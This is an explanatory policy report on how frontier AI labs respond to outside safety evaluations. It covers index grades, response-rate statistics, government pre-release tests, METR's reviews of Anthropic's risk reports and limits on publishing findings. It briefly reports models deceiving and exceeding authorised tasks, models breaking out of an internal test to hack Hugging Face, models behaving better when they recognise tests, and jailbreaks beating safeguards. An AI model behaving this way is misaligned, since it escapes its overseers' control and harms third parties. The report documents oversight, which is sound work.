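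The grades also depend mostly on public documents, and the institute admits that it can't check whether companies tell the truth in them. The institute graded safety frameworks using criteria from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study of twelve labs' frameworks, so similar results in the two projects aren't fully independent evidence.

These problems matter most for small differences between companies. They can't easily explain the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33, and they matter less for findings that readers can check for themselves.

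### The retreat from pause commitments

Several labs had promised in their frontier safety frameworks to stop developing or releasing a model if it came close to a specified danger level, whatever their rivals did. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these promises.

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backed away from its own commitments. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

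The labs can fairly cite competition as a reason for the change. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also backed the idea. But none of them promised to go first, and they wanted leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that others could verify.

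The index gave Anthropic little reason to keep its promise. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, and its safety framework still received the highest mark, a B-. The overall score is an average of six areas, so a lab can make up for a weaker promise with strong results elsewhere. If the reviewers had taken a full point off Anthropic's framework, its overall score would have fallen only to about 2.49, still a C+ and still first place.

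Other time-consuming precautions were also missing. None of the nine companies had run an uplift study on the flagship model the institute graded, and almost none had let independent experts review their safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. A company can publish a longer framework in a few weeks without delaying a product, but completing these tests might delay a launch.

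Companies have occasionally given up business after public criticism. In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon stopped police from using its face recognition software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades to oppose such sales since 2018, but the companies acted only after protests for racial equality spread across the United States.

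## Have frontier labs acted on outside safety findings?

Frontier labs have publicly documented a specific response to only about one in seven of the serious problems that outside testers reported. That figure, from the Belfer Center study, probably understates how often labs act, because they fix some faults without announcing it. The best-documented repairs followed private warnings from government testers. There is much less evidence that a published finding has made a lab delay or withdraw a model.

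### How 1,120 findings became 25 responses

Casper and colleagues covered reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They narrowed the findings in stages, then checked whether the company had publicly responded to each serious one.

| Stage | Number | Compared with the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 | |
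| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 | About 2.5 per report |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Findings with a qualifying company response | 25 | 14% |

Most of the 1,120 findings gave a company nothing to fix. For example, a tester might report that a new model solves slightly fewer hacking puzzles than the previous one. It is therefore fairer to compare the 25 responses with the 179 significant risks, of which 154, or 86 percent, had no qualifying response.

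To meet the researchers' strict standard, a company had to publicly credit the finding and take a specific step in proportion to the risk. The lab whose model answered 40 of 100 disguised requests for a toxic gas would meet that standard if it announced a new filter and said the tester's report had prompted the change. It would fall short if it added the same filter but announced only "improved safeguards", or if only the tester announced the repair. Crediting the tester but merely adding a warning to the app would probably fail too, since a warning wouldn't stop anyone who wanted the gas.

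The 154 findings may therefore include refusals, partial fixes and complete fixes that nobody announced, so it would be wrong to say that labs ignored 86 percent of serious findings. The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently and in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify.

### What 25 out of 179 can show

The share of findings that really led to a fix could be higher than 14 percent, because of silent fixes, or lower, because labs had already planned some of the credited repairs. The true share is

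**(25 + silent fixes − fixes already planned) ÷ 179**

Nobody outside the labs knows the two missing numbers. This table tries some invented ones.

| Silent fixes | Credited fixes already planned | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8% |
| 0 | 0 | 14% |
| 40 | 5 | 34% |
| 65 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 64% |

Counting silent fixes could raise the share far more than subtracting planned ones could lower it, because labs might have silently fixed any of 154 findings, while only 25 credited fixes could be subtracted. The true share is therefore more likely to be above 14 percent than below it. But for half of the findings to have led to a fix, labs would need to have made 65 silent fixes, more than twice as many as they made publicly.

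The British minister's claim that labs fixed "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release suggests that many repairs are never publicly announced. Labs also publish little about outside tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and some analyses have found that the quality of this reporting has declined. A lab that doesn't name its testers is unlikely to credit one of them with a particular fix.

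Judging labs only by published findings may also make them look less responsive than they are. If a lab fixes a fault during testing, the tester may have nothing adverse left to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that some agreements also let a developer keep adverse findings from the public. But labs may take more care over findings that the public can read, in which case they would respond even less often to unpublished ones.

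Some findings were also very recent. The study covered reports published up to August 2026 and came out on 18 November, so labs had about three months to respond to the latest ones. That is plenty of time to retrain a filter, but not always enough to redesign a safeguard and write about it. A lab may have responded to findings from 2023 by retiring the model, but that would not have fixed the problem if the next model had the same weakness.

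The overall response rate is also a poor guide to any one developer. Suppose one lab had received 60 of the 179 findings and responded to 20, while the other developers had received 119 and responded to five. The lab's rate would be 33 percent and the others' 4 percent, but the overall rate would still be 14 percent. Rates could differ as much between testers. A government institute that works with a lab's engineers before a launch can explain a fault in detail and ask what happened next, whereas an academic may publish a paper without speaking to the lab.

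This is one reason the 14 percent rate and the NTSB's acceptance rate of about 80 percent don't show that carmakers and aviation officials are six times as responsive as AI labs. The NTSB recommends a particular change and tracks the response for years. Many AI evaluators describe a problem without recommending a fix, and most have no such system for tracking what a lab did. Part of the gap between the two rates may come from this difference in follow-up rather than from how responsive the companies are.

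Testers could reduce the uncertainty by repeating old tests. Suppose they picked 40 of the 154 findings at random, tested the companies' current models, and found that 30 of the faults were still there. Labs could then have silently fixed at most about a quarter of the 154, which would put the true share at no more than about 35 percent, give or take sampling error. Testers wouldn't learn why the other ten faults had disappeared, but they would learn whether people were still exposed to the faults, which matters more.

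Even on a generous estimate, the study shows a serious weakness in the current arrangements, because someone who reads about a dangerous fault in a model usually cannot find out whether the company fixed it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs that information as much as a researcher does.

### How policymakers reacted

The researchers also found policy responses to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent. Only one of the 40 involved binding action.

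A lab that used this record to estimate its risk of binding action would have little to fear, since one case in 211 is a chance of about 0.5 percent. In the decision rule's invented figures, binding action costs the company $200 million, so that chance adds only $1 million to the expected cost of ignoring a finding. Other people's reactions add $20 million, bringing the total to $21 million, far below the $50 million cost of acting on the finding.

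But a lab would be unwise to rely on it. The study mostly covers the period before the American export controls of June 2026 and before the European Commission gained its power to fine AI companies that August. Policymakers may also react to many findings at once, as the sponsors of the three state laws did when they cited a series of incidents. Laws like these are hard to trace to any single report, so the study may understate how much evaluations influenced legislation.

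### Two joint tests before release

The American and British AI Safety Institutes, as both were then called, jointly tested two models in late 2024. They gave each company their findings before it released its model, and they published an overview afterwards.

The first model was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports tests of the model's biological and hacking abilities, its skill at software and AI development, and its safeguards. Known attacks got past the safeguards in most of US AISI's tests, and UK AISI's testers could also get past them routinely.

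Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results four weeks later. They did not describe any fix that Anthropic had made in response. Based on this account alone, an outsider would have to classify the finding as having no documented fix.

There were reasonable arguments for releasing the model anyway. The institutes noted that other companies' safeguards had the same weakness, so Anthropic would have been holding back a product over a problem that no company had solved. The model was also much less capable than today's, and a weak safeguard matters less when the model can't give much dangerous help. It solved 36 percent of the British institute's "apprentice" hacking tasks and scored well below human experts on most of the American institute's multiple-choice questions about biological research.

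That argument had limits even then. When the American testers gave the model specialised biology software, it sometimes did better than the human experts. The British institute also withheld its own biological results, so the public couldn't tell whether they were more worrying.

The institutes warned against reading too much into the safeguard tests. They had examined one version of the safeguards for a limited time, and developers have other ways to prevent misuse. Anthropic might also have improved the safeguards between the tests and the launch, but readers couldn't tell without a second test on the released version.

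The second model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published 13 days later, covered only the model's capabilities. o1 solved 45 percent of US AISI's 40 hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35 percent. It solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. On UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, however, o1 scored 36 percent and the best earlier model scored 46 percent.

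OpenAI had no obvious fault to fix. A company might add safeguards or restrict access in response to a finding about hacking ability, but only if the ability is high enough to worry about, and the two institutes' results conflicted. The version they tested also had trouble using software tools, and they warned that a better-adjusted one might score higher. It would be unfair to count OpenAI's lack of a public response to these results as a refusal.

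Neither test can show whether publication affects a launch, because both models were already on sale when the public learned the results. The private findings could have affected the launches, but the institutes had no power to delay a launch, and a lab that had already announced a date would have needed a strong reason to miss it.

### What the labs said they fixed in 2025

In September 2025, the two companies gave much more specific accounts of their work with the institutes. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI described two previously unknown security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have taken control of that computer during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed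 the flaws within one business day of receiving CAISI's report.

The British institute focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI said it had responded by making engineering fixes and training its filters further.

Anthropic gave a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Both institutes had tested successive versions of the filters that screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content. One weakness was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one fault.

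UK AISI describes improving developers' safeguards as one purpose of testing, since a developer can strengthen them after learning about a specific attack or a kind of harmful request that its model accepts.

The ChatGPT Agent case is probably the clearest example of an outside finding changing a frontier lab's product. OpenAI didn't know about the flaws, so it couldn't have already planned to fix them, and the fix came within one business day of the report, which leaves little room for another cause. OpenAI also named the tester, the problem and the response. Similar documentation in every case would largely solve the problem of determining whether outside findings caused the changes.

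The accounts of filter repairs are less conclusive. The companies chose which examples to publish and had an interest in showing that they cooperate with governments. A lab could truthfully describe the weaknesses it fixed and leave out those it didn't. Filter repairs are also harder to retest than fixes for ordinary security flaws. Once a software hole is closed, the same demonstration should fail every time, whereas a better filter may block most versions of a dangerous request and still miss a new one.

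These repairs followed private reports. In computer security, researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw first and publish after it is fixed, so that criminals can't learn of it from the publication and exploit it. The cases are therefore good evidence that labs act on outside findings, but they offer little evidence that publication made them act. The prospect of later publication may have added some pressure, but OpenAI already had a strong reason to act quickly because the flaws threatened its own customers. It could also fix them without withdrawing a feature or postponing a launch.

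### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

Some outside findings concern a company's reasoning about risk, and the company can respond by rewriting a document. Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are, and METR has reviewed several of them.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of the model's misbehaviour leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it disagreed about how much Anthropic's alignment tests could detect. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. METR had already noticed some minor misbehaviour that the tests missed, and it recommended that Anthropic investigate this further.

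METR reviewed the original report of 11 February and a revised one of 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version. METR's comments may well have contributed to the revision, but the order of events alone can't establish that.

METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed another Anthropic report, from February. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey about how people used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". That kind of mistake matters in a small survey. If seven of ten people answer "no", two answer "yes" and one leaves the question blank, counting the blank as a "no" raises the share of "no" answers from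 78 to 80 percent. The mistake is more serious if the person skipped the question because the answer was awkward.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes. In that version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that the report's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic seems to have been willing to correct its report, but the corrections didn't resolve METR's main objection.

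METR also asked Anthropic to report leading indicators, meaning evidence that would give earlier warning of faster AI progress. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, used at least one such indicator, but only in the private version. Anthropic may have been responding to METR's advice, or it may have wanted the measure for its own planning.

### Did METR push Anthropic over its own threshold?

Anthropic's frontier safety framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company would meet it if AI-assisted research doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

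The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), which compared the two. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

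On 5 November METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which accepted no payment, had placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data.

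METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its main evidence was Anthropic's scores on a combination of benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

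These numbers alone are not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If the company was improving its models at exactly twice the old rate and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. On that simple reading, AI had multiplied the company's speed by about 1.7. If the overall rate was three times the old one, the same calculation gives about 2.1. The threshold therefore falls within METR's range of uncertainty.

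METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that they appeared to have crossed it.

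Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic says publicly that AI has not yet doubled its pace |
| 12 August to 29 October | METR's staff work at Anthropic |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate and its criticism of the August report |
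| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, because of the models it expects to build |

*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the warning in its 2 November filing on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Eight days later, Anthropic gave much the same grounds for saying that it had met the threshold. It was therefore already close to this conclusion before METR published anything about the acceleration, which weakens the case, based on the dates from 5 to 10 November, that it was responding to METR's finding.

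But the 2 November filing doesn't show what Anthropic would have done without METR. METR's staff had been asking questions inside the company since August. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, so it must have seen a draft before 5 November, and it may have seen one before it filed. METR could have influenced the company through those private exchanges even if publication had no further effect.

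Anthropic was also finishing Mythos 5.2 and assessing whether that model met the threshold, and the results may have changed its view of what would come next. As Zinner points out, the statements of 9 and 10 November do not contradict each other, because one was about a single model and the other was about the company's overall progress.

Legal risk is another possible explanation. Anthropic made its announcement in a filing for a planned public stock sale, and investors can sue over a serious misstatement in such a filing. Once METR had published a different assessment, a cautious "may imminently meet" became harder to defend. The estimate also reached a wide audience. AP (2026) covered it the day it came out, and on 9 November Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain the full report. Changing one sentence in the filing was a small step by comparison.

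If that is what happened, publication influenced the company, but partly through an investor-protection law unrelated to AI safety. A lab that wasn't about to sell shares might have left its earlier statement unchanged.

Anthropic also didn't concede METR's main criticism, that models from July might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It could therefore announce that it had met the threshold and still maintain that its August report was right.

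The announcement was an acknowledgement, the first of the four steps from a finding to lower risk. It would not count as a response in the Belfer Center study, which requires a mitigation. In the 2 November filing, Anthropic said that it had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering a policy change to keep humans in control. Those statements are closer to a commitment, but they came before METR published.

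Outsiders can't easily investigate further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic made no redactions to that earlier METR review, which covered a different part of the August report. Dated drafts of the November filings would be the best evidence of METR's influence. If the lawyers wrote "we have met this threshold" before they saw METR's conclusions, METR deserves little credit.

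### The model OpenAI decided not to release

The most expensive known response to a safety test in 2026 followed a company's own findings. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The problems included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks, according to The Wall Street Journal.

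By contrast, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June even though, according to a British peer, AISI had found weaknesses in their safeguards. AISI's finding was external, while the other company gave up its launch over an internal result. The companies and the faults were different, so the comparison can't show that labs care more about internal tests, though there are good reasons why they might.

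OpenAI's own staff set the standard, ran the tests and could examine the model for as long as they needed. A manager who doubted the result could ask for another run the same afternoon. An outside tester with a few days of access has to persuade people who know the model better and may suspect that the test doesn't reflect how customers will use it. Internal testers can also raise a problem months before a launch, when the company hasn't yet promised customers anything.

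The kind of fault probably mattered as well. A bank could lose money on the first day if it let a model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions handle payments, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to act. The commercial reasons may be weaker when a model occasionally helps a stranger plan an attack, because it may still work perfectly for every paying customer.

The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. A company can shelve one version more easily when it has another nearly ready.

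Internal findings can be as non-binding as external ones. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, so the safety staff also depend on persuading someone with more authority. The public rarely hears when they fail to persuade them. If a lab's testers objected to five models and its leaders released four of them, outsiders might learn only about the fifth. One shelved model is therefore weak evidence of how often labs act on their own tests.

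The labs treat outside assessment mainly as support for their own internal assessments. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says companies' internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can contribute to either stage "where appropriate", for example by confirming a safety claim or supplying expertise the company lacks. Under this arrangement, the company still decides how a bad result affects the launch.

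Outside testers are nevertheless getting closer to these decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been expanding their work with them, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the testers' independence and the state of the science. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for four organisations, including METR, to carry out assessments from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

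Better access should help outsiders find faults while a lab can still fix them easily, but it will also make outsiders' influence harder to measure. If an assessor from METR and an OpenAI engineer notice the same problem in the same week, and the company postpones the model, even the people involved may disagree about whose finding led to the delay.

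## Who decides whether findings are published at all?

A tester can find a dangerous fault in an AI model but be unable to tell anyone outside the company. Labs that share unreleased models usually limit what testers may publish, and a government can withhold its own testers' results. If a finding stays secret, customers and reporters can't react to it, so p in the decision rule falls to almost zero. The company may still fix the fault, as OpenAI did with the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but not because of public pressure.

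### What labs let testers publish

The Future of Life Institute compared the terms that eight AI companies gave outside testers of models released in 2025. Much of its information came from the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company and model | Could testers publish their own findings? | What else affected what the public learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, after company review and possible redaction | Anthropic wrote its own summary of the main findings |
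| OpenAI, GPT-5 | With approval for tests before release; freely for independent tests of the released model | OpenAI had the final say on what its system card included |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated | The company didn't name the testers, and its staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes, after company review and possible redaction | xAI didn't name the testers |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Yes, without approval once the model was out | The tester it named belongs to a Chinese ministry |
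| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | No terms listed | No outside tests listed |

OpenAI's terms became much looser after launch, but by then testers had lost some of their access. Before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI gave at least one outside tester a version that had no filters and hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Customers can't get that version, so a tester who used it to learn what the underlying model could do would still need OpenAI's approval to publish the results.

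Company review doesn't always weaken a report, and METR published its full report on GPT-5. But a lab can make a finding much less useful without adding anything false. Suppose the lab in the running example reviews a draft reporting that its filter failed in 40 of 100 attempts. It first asks the tester to remove the exact wording of the disguised request, which is reasonable. It then asks the tester to remove the number because customers might misunderstand it. Finally, it changes "the filter fails" to "testing identified areas for improvement". A buyer reading the report can no longer tell whether the filter failed once or 40 times.

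Testers may also soften a report before the lab sees it, because they want access to the next model. This would be very hard to detect from outside, since the lab would have redacted nothing.

Many readers will see only the company's account. OpenAI let testers check its summary of their work for factual errors, which should catch wrong numbers but may not restore any that were left out. Google DeepMind let its testers choose their methods, but its staff decided how severe the results were. Google DeepMind didn't name the testers, so a reader who doubts those judgements doesn't know whom to ask.

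Z.ai's written terms were the least restrictive. But the tester it named, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is part of the ministry responsible for China's technology industry. A state tester may have its own reasons to withhold findings, even if the company lets it publish them.

Anthropic used its right to redact in November 2026, when METR published its estimate of how much faster the company was improving its models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, because a report that warns about rapid AI progress could do harm if it made progress faster. But the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust, and the company under review chose which evidence they could see.

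### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out an executive order on AI security that the president had signed a week earlier. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. Officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

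The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. CAISI could therefore still warn a lab about a fault, and the lab could fix it. But the public would no longer learn what CAISI had found, or be able to ask why a lab hadn't acted.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but later events fit its account. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". By August, more members of Congress were asking about the halt, and CAISI still hadn't resumed publishing in November.

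In a letter his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Budd argued that open findings help other researchers. He also praised CAISI for exposing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so that American businesses could avoid them. This is a useful public service, but it also suggests how a government might publish selectively. If officials published ten faults in Chinese models but withheld ten similar faults in American models, readers would wrongly conclude that the American models were safer.

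CAISI had already lost some of its independence by the time of the halt. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

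In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In the AP story, which ABC News carried, critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think working more closely with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre might test more models and still publish nothing. As long as it doesn't publish, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone has changed its findings.

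### A testing framework the public can't read

The June executive order also called for a voluntary framework for testing new models before release. Under the order, the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before launch, and selected "trusted partners" could also use it early. The White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but it didn't publish the framework.

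The order classified the method for measuring a model's hacking ability and the threshold at which the framework applies, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

At a meeting in early August, the White House showed companies the final version of the rules but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so they had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". Companies that weren't at the meeting knew even less, and Semafor reported industry concern that they might not volunteer for a review they didn't understand.

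The nonprofit Protect Democracy tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It asked four agencies for documents on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. In *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), its lawyers argued that new models were going through a secret review whose rules the public couldn't examine in time to matter.

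On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which ran to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what they were:

- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority.
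- Messages to AI labs, 28 in all, identifying the trusted partners that could use a model before release.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused disclosure despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

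The argument about customer lists is plausible, because a rival could use them to approach a lab's biggest clients. The national security claim is harder to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may include details of the classified threshold. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government's reasons were valid.

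People need to know the rules in the framework to interpret the government's silence, even though the framework is not itself a finding. Suppose a lab launches a model and officials publish nothing about it. They may have tested the model and found no serious fault, found one and told only the lab, or never tested the model at all. Without the framework, a hospital that wants to buy the model can't tell which of these happened.

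Axios' sources also said the framework gave companies no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The gap matters because OpenAI's models had recently broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

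### Findings that name nobody

A tester can also publish a finding but protect the company by leaving out its name. In May 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, released test results for five AI models without naming them. It found that all five were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get past their safeguards.

The report was still useful to policymakers, who could see that the problem wasn't limited to one careless company. Businesses could also learn from it not to rely on any model's built-in safeguards. But a customer couldn't use it to choose a safer model, and a reporter couldn't ask a particular lab when it would fix the fault. On the ladder of powers, the institute had got as far as publishing its findings, but not as far as naming the companies.

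Anonymity does the most damage when the results differ. If four models block 95 of 100 dangerous requests and the fifth blocks 20, readers can't tell which lab did badly, and the four better labs get no credit for their work. Such a report might even make customers trust all five labs a little less because of one lab's carelessness.

A new institute that depends on voluntary access may have a good reason to leave out model names at first, since anonymous results might reassure labs while both sides agree on methods. But it would need to start naming models eventually, as the British and American institutes did in their joint reports later that year.

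### The case for keeping findings secret

Some details are dangerous to publish. If a tester prints the exact wording that gets a model to explain how to make a toxic gas, readers can copy it immediately. Test results alone can also help an attacker, because a table of hacking scores shows which model to use. A lab can remove the first danger by fixing the filter before the report comes out, but it can't patch a model's hacking ability as easily.

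This argument is strongest for recipes and working attacks, and weaker for a bare statement that a safeguard failed, especially when others could find the same weakness by trying a few prompts. It also doesn't justify keeping a finding secret forever if the lab has fixed the fault or retired the model.

Labs also have trade secrets to protect, and these become harder to separate from safety findings as testers get closer to the work. A tester who sends questions to a model over the internet learns little about how the lab trained it. One who works in the lab's offices may overhear plans for the next model or see how the lab runs its experiments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that a company may fear that assessors will uncover improprieties that expose it to lawsuits. That fear is understandable, but those may be the findings the public most needs to know about.

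A tester that publishes its findings can also lose access, because a lab that expects an embarrassing report may stop sharing its unreleased models. Confidential testing could therefore lead to more repairs, even if labs fix a smaller share of the faults found. Suppose, as an invented example, that five labs each have ten serious faults in their next model. If a tester insists on publishing everything, only two labs let it in, and they fix 60 percent of their 20 faults, or 12. If it promises confidentiality, all five take part and fix 40 percent of their 50 faults, or 20.

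In this example, the confidential approach does better as long as labs fix more than 24 percent of the faults reported to them privately. But only the labs and the tester would know the percentage, so the public would not notice if it fell from 40 to 10. Confidential testing therefore needs another check, such as an official who sees every finding and has the power to act on neglected ones.

### Publishing part of a finding

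Findings can be published in part. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out four levels of disclosure, from no information to a detailed report. Testers could also give a simple rating or delay the details until the lab has fixed the fault. This table shows what readers might learn from each approach if the lab's filter failed in 40 of 100 attempts.

| What comes out | What a reader might learn |
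|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, including whether a test took place |
| A statement that a review took place | An outside organisation tested the filter |
| A rating | Protection against chemical misuse is weak |
| A summary | Disguised requests often get past the filter, and the lab is working on it |
| A detailed report with redactions | The filter failed in 40 of 100 attempts, but the tester has left out the wording |
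| A full report after the repair | How the attack worked and how often it succeeds against the new filter |

Publishing only the fact that a review took place may be worse than publishing nothing, because a lab could advertise the review without revealing that it went badly. A rating avoids this, but it gives the lab's customers little idea of what went wrong. Delaying the full report deals well with the risk of attacks, provided that the tester sets the publication date in advance. Otherwise, a lab could keep the report secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

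*Embedded Assessments* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations that the lab hasn't yet acted on. The lab would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but only within narrow limits. The tester would keep control of the text so that the lab couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

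The tester would also state whether the redactions affected the report's conclusions. If a lab removed two pages, readers could ignore the gap if the tester wrote that they contained only employees' names, but would know to be more cautious about the conclusion if the tester wrote that they contained the main evidence. METR gave readers such a warning in November when it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted much of its most informative evidence. A warning doesn't replace the evidence, but it stops a lab from hiding how important the removed material was.

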